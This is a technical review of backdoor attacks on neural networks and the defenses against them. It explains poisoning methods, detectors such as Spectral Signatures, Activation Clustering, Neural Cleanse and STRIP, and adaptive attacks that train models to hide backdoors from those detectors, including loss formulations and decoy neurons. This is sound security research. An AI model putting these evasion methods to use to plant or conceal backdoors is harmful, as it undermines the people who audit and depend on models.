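# Adaptive Backdoor Attacks That Evade Detection and Removal

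## What a backdoor is and how attacks and defenses are measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses on a face or, in a language model, a phrase in the prompt. Few people build every part of the models they use. Most download datasets, rent training from cloud services or start from models that strangers have published, and each of these gives an attacker a chance to insert a backdoor.

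Researchers described the first backdoor attacks on neural networks in 2017 and the first defenses in 2018. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers tested 183 defenses published up to 2025. Most of the evidence about backdoors comes from experiments. A catalogue of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists a few real cases of corrupted training data, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, but none involved a planted trigger.

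### One poisoned classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, among them airplanes, frogs and trucks. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 150 of the training images, stamps the same small patch onto each and changes their labels to "airplane". The victim then trains a classifier on the whole set in the usual way. The share of altered examples is the poison rate:

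$$\frac{150}{50{,}000} = 0.003 = 0.3\%$$

Qi, Xie and colleagues ran this attack on a small image network in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022). Training pushes the network to match every label, and the patch is the only thing the 150 images have in common. The network therefore learns to label images with the patch "airplane", in addition to whatever it learns about real airplanes.

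Two numbers describe the result. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D_{nt} : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D_{nt}|}$$

where $f$ is the model, $T$ stamps the trigger onto an image, $y_t$ is the target class and $D_{nt}$ is the set of test images that do not already belong to that class. The last condition matters. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images really are airplanes, and if they counted, a perfectly clean model would score an ASR of about 10%. Qi and colleagues measured 99.9% for the patch attack. On the 9,000 remaining test images, that would be all but nine.

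The other number is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for the same network trained on unaltered data. The victim would not notice the half-point difference, because they have no clean copy of the model to compare with and the difference is within normal variation between training runs. In *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the drawbacks of defenses, clean accuracy varied by more than a full point across runs that differed only in their random seed.

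Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the patch attack in *BadNets*. Their road-sign detector misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when the signs had a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced what is now called the Blend attack, which mixes a faint picture $k$ into the whole image $x$ as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. With 115 such images in a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000, the attack reached an ASR above 80%. With sunglasses as the trigger, 57 images gave an ASR above 90%.

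Both measures need careful interpretation. A trigger can also reduce a clean model's accuracy. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on the signs, their clean detector's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored detector's fell to 1.3%. For this reason, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) computes both measures on the backdoored model and a clean counterpart, using the same triggered images. Poisoning can also fail to implant a strong backdoor. In one set of eleven poisoned training runs in *TARE*, three reached an ASR of only 37%, 64% and 75%, though their clean accuracy looked normal. Testing a defense on one of those three models would credit it for a weakness the backdoor already had.

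### What the attacker controls

A data-only attacker can alter some training examples but nothing else. The CIFAR-10 attacker above is an example. Chen and colleagues also studied a data-only attacker, which they assumed had no knowledge of the victim's model or the rest of the training set. Some data-only attackers cannot change the labels. NIST notes that these "clean-label" attacks usually need more poisoned examples but are more realistic, since the victim may do the labeling.

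A training-control attacker trains the model and hands it over. In the original *BadNets* setting, a customer sends a network design and a dataset to a training service, then checks the returned model's accuracy on private test images. The service can change the training procedure as well as poison the data, so it can train the model to avoid the traces that a known detector measures. A data-only attacker can influence those traces only indirectly.

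A weight-or-code attacker edits a model's weights or architecture, or the software that trains or compiles it. The attack may use no poisoned examples, in which case even a perfect audit of the training data would not detect it.

Studies often mix these settings. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares ten attacks, of which five only poison data, four also control training and one modifies a finished model. The name "BadNets" is also ambiguous. Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process, but most later work, including that of Qi and colleagues, uses the name for a version of the patch attack that only poisons data.

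Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Backdoor Learning*, that the attacker can do more and the defender less as one moves from downloaded data to outsourced training to downloaded models. An attack that needs only data also works for someone who controls the training, but the reverse is not true. By 2022, several teams with control of training had made poisoned and clean examples indistinguishable inside the model, while Qi and colleagues, using data alone, could only reduce the difference between them. A successful evasion by an attacker who controls training therefore shows a risk to people who download models, but it is much weaker evidence of a risk to people who train their own on scraped data.

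### What the defender has, and four different jobs

Defenders' access varies just as much. Someone who trains a model can inspect the training data. Someone who downloads a model may have only the finished weights, and a customer of an online service can only send inputs and read outputs. Many defenses also need clean data, a set of examples the defender trusts. Abad and colleagues describe a small clean set as a standard assumption in the literature, but they call access to clean *training* data unrealistic for models that spread through public repositories. Other defenses need a trusted reference model or a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored. NIST mentions one type of detector that requires training thousands of such models. A defense's detection rate applies only to defenders who have the access, data and models it requires.

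The word "defense" covers four tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

Defenders can intervene earliest by filtering poisoned examples out of the dataset before the final training run. Many filters work on latent representations, the lists of numbers by which an inner layer of the model represents each input. In the small network that Qi and colleagues used, each list has 64 numbers. If the stamped images produce lists that look unlike those of real airplanes, a filter can pick them out. Qi and colleagues score filters by the share of poisoned examples removed and the share of clean examples lost with them. On the patch attack, an early filter called Spectral Signatures removed 147 of the 150 stamped images (98%) and about 2,100 clean ones (4.2%). After retraining, the ASR was 1.3%. This is close to the minimum, since a model that gets 8% of images wrong will label roughly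 1% of images of other things as airplanes by accident.

A defender without the training data can try to determine whether the model as a whole has a backdoor. This was the original focus of TrojAI, a US government research program that later put more emphasis on removal, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). One approach is trigger inversion, which uses optimization to search for an input change that makes the suspect model misbehave. Neural Cleanse is the best-known early example. The false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate when testing whole models. If ten models in a repository of 10,000 are backdoored, a detector that catches all ten but also flags 5% of clean models would produce about 500 false alarms. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how their defense affects a clean model.

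A third type of defense catches triggered inputs at run time without removing the backdoor. STRIP, a defense from 2019, mixes each incoming image with several clean ones. This makes the model's prediction uncertain for an ordinary image, but a strong trigger keeps producing the same prediction. In tests by Qi and colleagues, STRIP caught every input stamped with the *BadNets* patch, at a setting that also rejected one in ten ordinary inputs.

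The remaining task is removal, and three techniques come up again and again:

- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset. With clean data, the hope is that the model gradually forgets the trigger.
- Pruning deletes neurons or weights. Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons in their road-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present, which suggests that a defender could cut such neurons out.
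- Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one. Some defenses use a variant in which a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model acts as teacher for the original.

Claims that a defense removes a backdoor need both clean accuracy and ASR. When Qi and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning, an early pruning defense, to a model with the *BadNets* patch, clean accuracy fell to 80.7% and the ASR was still 88.9%. A distillation defense lowered the ASR to 3.1% on the same attack, but clean accuracy fell to 83.1%. Whether that model counts as repaired depends on how much accuracy loss its owner can accept. Yet clean accuracy was reported for fewer than half of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

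Results also depend on how much effort goes into removing the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5% and limits fine-tuning to five passes through the data, on the grounds that enough fine-tuning amounts to retraining the model and will remove any backdoor. A claim that a backdoor survived fine-tuning therefore holds only for the amount of fine-tuning tested. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) warns that a low ASR after repair does not show robust removal. The ASR covers one trigger at one moment, and a different version of the trigger or later training might still bring the behavior out.

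### Why catching every known attack is not enough

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it has to beat. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model without a backdoor gets them wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines a strict version in which the attacker starts after the defense is completely specified, may use everything known about it, and is limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. If the defender then changes the defense, the test starts over.

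To see why this matters, let $D(a)$ be the rate at which a detector catches attack $a$. A paper tests it on a set $K$ of known attacks. The defender needs to know how it does on the set $A$ of all attacks that the threat model allows. Since $K$ is only a part of $A$,

$$\min_{a \in A} D(a) \le \min_{a \in K} D(a)$$

The published result is an upper limit on the defense's protection against an attacker who can choose any attack. Testing more known attacks is worthwhile because it can lower that limit. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large public benchmark, ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defense because its developers thought that papers on new methods often made too few comparisons. But even a larger set of known attacks leaves out future ones designed using the detector's code.

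The gap can be large because detectors measure a side effect of the backdoor, such as a separate cluster of latent representations, rather than the backdoor itself. The designers of the standard attacks mostly wanted a high ASR and had no reason to suppress that side effect, so all their attacks show it. *Low-ASR Backdoors* argues that this emphasis on strong attacks has shaped how researchers build and test defenses. An attacker who knows about the side effect can accept a slightly lower ASR to weaken it.

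In tests by Qi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the best filter, SPECTRE, removed at least 96% of the poisoned examples from each of six existing attacks. They also tested two attacks designed to keep poisoned and clean examples from forming separate clusters, and SPECTRE removed 7% of the poisoned examples from one and none from the other. Before any defense, one of these two attacks, an adapted version of Blend, had an ASR of 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend. The other, which uses patches, still reached 97.5%.

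"Adaptive" describes an attack's relation to a particular defense, not its general strength. SPECTRE left the patch version intact, but Neural Cleanse, which does not depend on clusters, reduced its ASR to 2.2%.

When the inventors of a defense attack it themselves and fail, that is only weak evidence that the defense works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defenses against adversarial examples that they examined, even though the inventors of each had attempted an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive evaluation can't be automated and that each defense needs an attack tuned to it.

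## 2018 to 2019: The first defenses and the attack published with one of them

In 2018 and 2019, researchers published five defenses that became standard points of comparison. Four look for a side effect of the backdoor in the training data, in the finished model or in the model's outputs while it is in use. The fifth, Fine-Pruning, tries to remove a backdoor without first checking whether there is one. All five depend on assumptions about how backdoors behave, which an attacker can try to violate.

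### Filtering the training data

Two filters from November 2018, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, protect people who train their own models on data they did not collect, against attackers who can tamper only with that data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, letting it learn the backdoor, and then compares its latent representations of images that share a label. Training amplifies whatever helps predict the label, and the trigger predicts it very well, so the trigger stands out more in these representations than in the raw pixels. Comparing the pixels directly does not work because ordinary images of the same thing already differ too much.

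Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the representation $R(x_i)$ of every image in a class and subtract the class average $\bar{R}$. They then find the direction $v$ along which the remaining differences are largest, known in linear algebra as the top singular vector. Each image gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

When a few hundred poisoned images all lie to one side of the class, they stretch the data in that direction, so $v$ points roughly toward them. In one test, adding airplane images with a trigger to the "bird" class increased the top singular value, which measures this stretch, from 1,194 to 1,613. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model from scratch.

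The defender has to guess the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes 1.5 times that number from every class, since the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. In the test by Qi and colleagues, which had 150 poisoned images, the filter removed 225 images from each of ten classes. This accounts for the roughly 2,100 clean images it threw away.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works under a certain condition. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. A cutoff along $v$ then separates the groups, with an error rate below $\varepsilon$ in each, if

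$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The averages need to be about 11 times $\sigma$ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24 times $\sigma$ apart if 1% is. The constant 6 is not the best possible, so the filter may work with smaller gaps too. But the formula shows that an attacker could evade the filter by poisoning fewer images or bringing the two averages closer together.

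The experiments used CIFAR-10, with a single pixel or a small X or L as the trigger and 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. In the main results, filtering and retraining brought the ASR to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean data. Among the runs with 250 poisoned images, the filter caught all of them in the four where the ASR was above 97%, but missed 57 in the run with the lowest ASR, 74%. Retraining still removed that backdoor, but these results suggest that an attacker who accepts a weaker backdoor also leaves a weaker signature.

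Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Blend attack) introduced Activation Clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They reasoned that a backdoored network labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the sign's features, but gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it detects a stop sign plus the trigger. The two images should therefore produce different activations in the last hidden layer. The method reduces each image's activations in that layer to ten numbers, then uses k-means to split each class into two clusters.

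K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and have it classify the images in that cluster. If $l$ images receive the label they had in the dataset and $p$ receive the most common other label, the score is

$$\mathrm{ExRe} = \frac{l}{p}$$

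A score below 1 means the new model's predictions mostly differ from the labels, so the cluster is probably poisoned. In the experiments, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. Another test, which takes less computation, compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poisoned data usually split 85 to 15.

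On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. On US road signs and movie reviews, the accuracy was 100%. The method also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, which might have led k-means to split the class by digit. However, at least 10% of the target class was poisoned in all these tests, while the 150 images in the CIFAR-10 attack described earlier make up about 3% of the "airplane" class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that representations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

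Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker would have to create poisoned examples that produce the same activations as the target class, without knowing the victim's network or training settings. They saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" under these conditions, but called for more work on the question. Qi and colleagues later found a way using only poisoned data.

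### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, proposed a test that needs only the model and some correctly labeled images, not the training data. To make a classifier label every image an airplane, an attacker would normally have to change much of each image. If the model has a backdoor for that class, a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign all images to that class, and then checks whether one of these patches is unusually small.

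The search has two unknowns, a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For a class $t$, it solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The first term is small when the model $f$ outputs $t$. The second penalizes the size of the mask, $|m|$, which is roughly the number of pixels it replaces. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

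To decide what counts as suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse compares each mask size with the median. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance from that median, and the anomaly index of class $t$ is

$$\frac{\big||m_t| - \mathrm{median}\big|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}$$

Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 20. A class whose mask covers 12 pixels would have an index of 88/29.7, or about 3.0. Neural Cleanse flags any class with a mask smaller than the median and an index above 2.

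Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and six clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method was less precise at identifying the class the attacker had chosen. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the correct class along with 23 others.

The reconstructed patch did not always match the attacker's trigger. For one model whose trigger covered about 3,500 pixels, the search found a patch with a mask size of 311 in a different part of the image. The reconstructed patches were still useful for repairing the models. The team stamped them onto clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned each model briefly, which reduced the ASR of the original triggers to 6.7% or less. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the ASR above 93% in all four models with *BadNets* backdoors.

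Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that works on any image, and that the attacker has targeted only a few classes. Wang and colleagues tested cases that break these assumptions. On a traffic-sign model with images of 32 by 32 pixels, the index fell below the threshold once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. Detection also became unreliable when the attacker put separate backdoors into more than eight of the 43 classes. The reconstructed patches were still accurate, but so many were small that none stood out. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind also miss triggers that are not patches, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

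### Blending inputs at run time

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check each input as it arrives. Their defender needs a few clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. STRIP blends the incoming image with $N$ clean images, usually 100, and runs the model on every blend. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$, the score is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

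$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

With $M = 10$ classes, $H$ runs from 0, when the model assigns all the probability to one class for every blend, to about 3.3, when it assigns equal probability to all ten. If a clean handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0, the model's predictions are uncertain and change from blend to blend. If the 8 has a trigger for the class "7", the model keeps predicting "7" with high confidence. STRIP rejects inputs whose $H$ is below a threshold. The defender measures $H$ on clean images and sets the threshold to give an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1%.

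At that setting, STRIP caught all the triggered images in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Gao and colleagues report an average miss rate of 0.46%, but STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered images when the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits. It also caught large triggers, including a faint picture covering the whole image, a kind of trigger that can get past Neural Cleanse.

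Gao and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defense. They blended 600 poisoned images with random clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data, so that the model would learn to be uncertain about blends even when they contained the trigger. The ASR stayed at 99.95%, and clean and triggered inputs had similar entropy. But the attack pushed the entropy of clean inputs above 3.0, close to random guessing, and a defender who measured clean inputs would notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoids this with an attacker who also controls training and penalizes any shift in entropy. This made the entropy distributions of clean and triggered inputs nearly identical to each other and to those of the original model, with an ASR of 95%.

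STRIP depends on the trigger overriding everything else in the image. An attacker can avoid this with a source-specific backdoor, which works only on images of certain classes. To build one, the attacker adds to the training data some images from other classes that have the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore the trigger in those classes. Gao and colleagues made such a backdoor for CIFAR-10 that worked on 98% of images from seven source classes but on only 12% of trucks and 20% of ships. They conceded that STRIP is not effective against it.

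Neural Cleanse has the same weakness to source-specific backdoors, because no small patch sends all images to the target class. Wang and colleagues proposed searching every pair of source and target classes instead, which worked in one test on handwritten digits but multiplies the computation by the number of classes. They suggested a faster search that might avoid this, but did not evaluate it in detail. An attacker who can only poison the training data can build a source-specific backdoor, so evading both detectors did not require control of the training process.

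### Fine-Pruning and the pruning-aware attack

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) appeared in May 2018, before the four detectors. It assumes a very strong attacker, who trains the model for a customer and may even set its weights by hand. The customer has a private set of clean examples. In their earlier work on *BadNets*, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had found neurons that only the trigger activated, and the new defense is meant to delete such neurons.

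Their first defense was pruning alone. The defender runs the model on clean examples, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers detect visual or sound patterns), and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The first deletions have no effect because those neurons respond to nothing. The next deletions remove neurons that only the trigger activates, and the ASR falls sharply. After that, clean accuracy starts to fall. The defender cannot measure the ASR, so they stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, here 4%.

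Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoors: sunglasses in a face-recognition model, a noise pattern in a model that recognizes spoken digits, and a sticky note on traffic signs. Pruning reduced the ASR to 0%, 13% and 35% respectively. The backdoors stopped working once the defender deleted 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

They then asked whether an attacker could make the backdoor and the normal task share the same neurons. Their pruning-aware attack has four steps:

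1. The attacker trains a normal model on clean data.
2. The attacker prunes the dormant neurons, as the defender would.
3. The attacker retrains the smaller network on poisoned data. With the spare neurons gone, the backdoor has to use neurons that the normal task also needs. If there is too little room for both, the attacker puts a neuron back and tries again.
4. The attacker restores the other deleted neurons, since the customer expects a network of the original size, and lowers their biases (a constant added to each neuron's input) so that they stay dormant.

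The restored neurons are decoys, because a defender who prunes the least active neurons will delete them first, which leaves the backdoor intact. In the face-recognition model, about 84% of the neurons in the layer were dormant for both clean and triggered inputs.

The attack defeated pruning on all three tasks. On faces, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR began to drop. On spoken digits, pruning still reduced the ASR to 13%, but clean accuracy fell by 55% instead of 4%. On traffic signs, accuracy fell while the ASR stayed high. The separate "backdoor neurons" seen in *BadNets* therefore resulted from ordinary training, and not every backdoor needs them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can work through how strongly a shared neuron responds, or by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

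They responded by fine-tuning the model on clean data after pruning it. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor because clean data doesn't activate the backdoor neurons, so training leaves their weights unchanged. Pruning removes those neurons. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only the decoys, but the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task, so fine-tuning changes their weights. The table gives the ASR for each combination.

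| Attack | Defense | Faces | Spoken digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 100% | 77.0% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary | Fine-tuning | 0% | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| Ordinary | Fine-pruning | 0% | 2.0% | 28.8% |
| Pruning-aware | None | 99.8% | 78.0% | 89.9% |
| Pruning-aware | Fine-tuning | 0% | 52.0% | 41.9% |
| Pruning-aware | Fine-pruning | 0% | 0% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and raised it on traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack is harder to stop because it has no target class, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

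Liu and colleagues also described the contest as a game in which the defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus ASR. On spoken digits, the payoff for fine-pruning was 0.968 against the ordinary attack and 0.986 against the pruning-aware one, while the payoff for fine-tuning was 0.555 and 0.468. Fine-pruning is therefore the better choice against either attack. But these are the attacker's only two options in the game, and neither was designed to beat fine-pruning. Under the strict definition of an adaptive attack, fine-pruning should have been tested against a new attack designed to beat it.

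Liu and colleagues acknowledged the gap. They said a successful attacker would have to deliver backdoored weights that further training on clean data would barely change, and they could not rule out that such weights exist. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise amounts to retraining from scratch, but did not know how much noise a defender would need.

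When Wang and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to their own traffic-sign model, the model's performance dropped rapidly. Later pruning defenses choose which neurons to remove in other ways, for example by adding noise to the neurons' weights and seeing which neurons activate the backdoor.

### What researchers expected in 2019

Many researchers thought these side effects were general properties of backdoors. Tran and colleagues attributed spectral signatures to "all known backdoor attacks" and argued that the signatures were a barrier to attackers because the victim's own training produces them. Wang and colleagues called Neural Cleanse "robust and generalizable", though they had tested it only on images and warned that attackers might find many other countermeasures. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), which extends STRIP beyond images, argues that the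 approach could work on any model or architecture because it examines only outputs. According to Qi and colleagues, separation in latent representations was so common that researchers built a whole family of defenses on the assumption that it would occur.

This confidence had evidence behind it, since the signals had appeared on several datasets and network designs and, in the case of Activation Clustering, in text as well as images. But most of the attacks in these tests used a fixed, visible pattern and wrong labels, and the tests of the two data filters included no attack designed to avoid them. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Neural Cleanse and similar methods as good at finding fixed patches but possibly ineffective against less visible triggers.

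*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, available by October 2019, provided one counterexample. It tested Spectral Signatures on an attack that changes only the training data, using poisoned images with plausible labels and no visible trigger. The target class had 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned. The test favored the defender, who knew which class to check and could remove 135 images. Spectral Signatures still found no poisoned images for most pairs of source and target classes, and about half of them in its best case. The poisoned images' representations were too close to those of clean images in the target class for the defense to separate them.

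## 2019 to 2022: Attackers who train the model against the detector

An attacker who trains the model can measure a detector's signal at every training step and adjust the weights to reduce it, so Tran and colleagues' argument that spectral signatures are a barrier to attackers does not apply. The attack that kept STRIP's entropy unchanged worked this way. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers used the same method against Neural Cleanse, both data filters and several newer detectors.

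### Adding the detector to the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the network's answers are wrong. The attacker uses a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda D$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's error on ordinary images with correct labels. $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is its error on triggered images, with the attacker's target class treated as the correct label. $D$ is the detector's signal, a number that grows as the backdoor becomes easier to detect. Against Spectral Signatures, for example, $D$ could be the distance between the average representations of clean and triggered images. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the backdoor counts relative to the other two goals.

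When $\lambda$ is 0, this is ordinary backdoor training. When $\lambda$ is 1, a change to the weights that adds 0.02 to the two error terms is worthwhile if it lowers $D$ by more than 0.02. When $\lambda$ is 10, lowering $D$ by more than 0.002 is enough. As $\lambda$ grows, the signal shrinks, and eventually clean accuracy or the ASR falls. In the extreme, the network could give every image the same representation, which would bring $D$ to zero but make the classifier useless.

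The goals don't have to conflict much before that point. If an image of a frog with the trigger has the same representation as an image of an airplane, the remaining layers will label it "airplane", so hiding the backdoor also helps it work. Large networks can also give nearly the same answers with many different weights, and ordinary training doesn't favor the ones that hide a trigger.

### A second network in place of the detector

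Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, wanted an attack that would work against any detector based on latent representations. Instead of copying one detector's formula, they trained a second network, the discriminator, to predict from an image's representation whether the image had the trigger. The classifier's loss was

$$L_{\text{class}} - \lambda L_{\text{disc}}$$

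where $L_{\text{class}}$ is its labeling error on clean and triggered images together and $L_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's error. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator makes mistakes. Both networks keep learning, so the discriminator picks up any remaining difference and the classifier's training then reduces it. If the two sets of representations end up with the same distribution, no detector that examines only those representations can separate them.

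Tan and Shokri tested two network designs, DenseNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They put a 4-by-4-pixel white square in the corner of 5% of the training images, trained an ordinary backdoored model, and then trained it further with the discriminator. In each cell of the table, the number before the arrow is for the ordinary backdoor and the number after it is for the hidden one.

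| Network and dataset | Poisoned images left by Spectral Signatures | ASR after Spectral Signatures and retraining | ASR after Activation Clustering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% → 63.0% | 1.1% → 97.3% | 1.7% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% → 68.5% | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.0% → 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% → 46.9% | 1.5% → 97.3% | 1.9% → 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% → 54.4% | 0.3% → 90.3% | 1.1% → 74.3% |

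On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed just under half of the target class, but against the hidden backdoor it caught about as many poisoned images as random deletion would have. For Activation Clustering, Tan and Shokri favored the defender by assuming it would always discard the more heavily poisoned cluster. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split between poisoned and clean images and about 0 for a random one. The index fell from at least 0.979 to between 0.0006 and 0.642.

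The third defense, a pruning method from the *Neural Cleanse* paper, deletes the neurons whose average activation changes most when the trigger is present. Tan and Shokri gave the defender the true trigger, but the method still failed against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four combinations of network and dataset, and they left those two out. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, pruning removed the hidden backdoor only after clean accuracy had dropped to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

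For the other combination, DenseNet on traffic signs, they targeted the pruning defense directly. They ran the defense themselves to find the backdoor neurons, then trained the model to shrink those neurons' activations by a factor of 100,000 while still giving the same answers. The changes in these neurons were now tiny, so the defense deleted ordinary neurons first. Clean accuracy collapsed and the ASR went up. The same defense had completely removed the ordinary backdoor while lowering accuracy by about 8%.

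The filter results are less damaging than they look, because the poisoned images were the same before and after the arrow and only the network that computed their representations changed. A defender using either filter as intended would train an ordinary network on the suspect data and get the result before the arrow, where Spectral Signatures removed at least 97% of the poisoned images. The result after the arrow applies only to a defender who has the poisoned data but examines it with the attacker's network. The final model was also retrained in the ordinary way, so the surviving images probably left a normal signature in it, and a second round of filtering might have caught them. The attack is a more realistic threat to someone who downloads a finished model and uses its representations to screen incoming images.

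### Other ways to train a signal away

Tan and Shokri used a fixed, visible trigger, but Doan, Lao and Li (2021) optimized the trigger as well in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*. A small generator network adds faint noise to each image, with a strict limit on how much any pixel can change. The penalty $D$ applies to the generator, not the classifier. The generator learns noise that makes the classifier choose the target class and gives the altered images representations like those of clean ones.

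For $D$, Doan and colleagues used a form of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one cloud of points has to move to match another. This is hard to compute when each representation has 512 numbers but easy along a single line, where it is enough to sort both sets of points and pair them in order. They projected the representations onto one line per class, using the directions by which the final layer distinguishes the classes, and combined the results:

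$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} W_c^2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $W_c$ is the distance between the clean and triggered images along the line for class $c$. CIFAR-10 needs ten lines, while the usual version of this distance needs 1,000 to 10,000 random lines.

On CIFAR-10, the model had a clean accuracy of 94% and an ASR of 99%. Across the same four combinations that Tan and Shokri used, the adjusted Rand index was between 0.0002 and 0.10. Neural Cleanse did not flag the models, and STRIP's entropy scores were similar for clean and triggered images. But some signal remained that a more sensitive detector might use. On CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues measured a distance of 0.084 between triggered images and clean images of the target class, compared with 0.027 between two random sets of clean images. For LIRA, a similar attack without the penalty, the distance between triggered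 and clean images was 0.261.

Two attacks from 2022 have the same aim. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, Qian and Zhang, 2022) mixes the representations of clean and triggered images while changing fewer than 1% of the pixels. *DEFEAT* (2022) constrains the representations during training.

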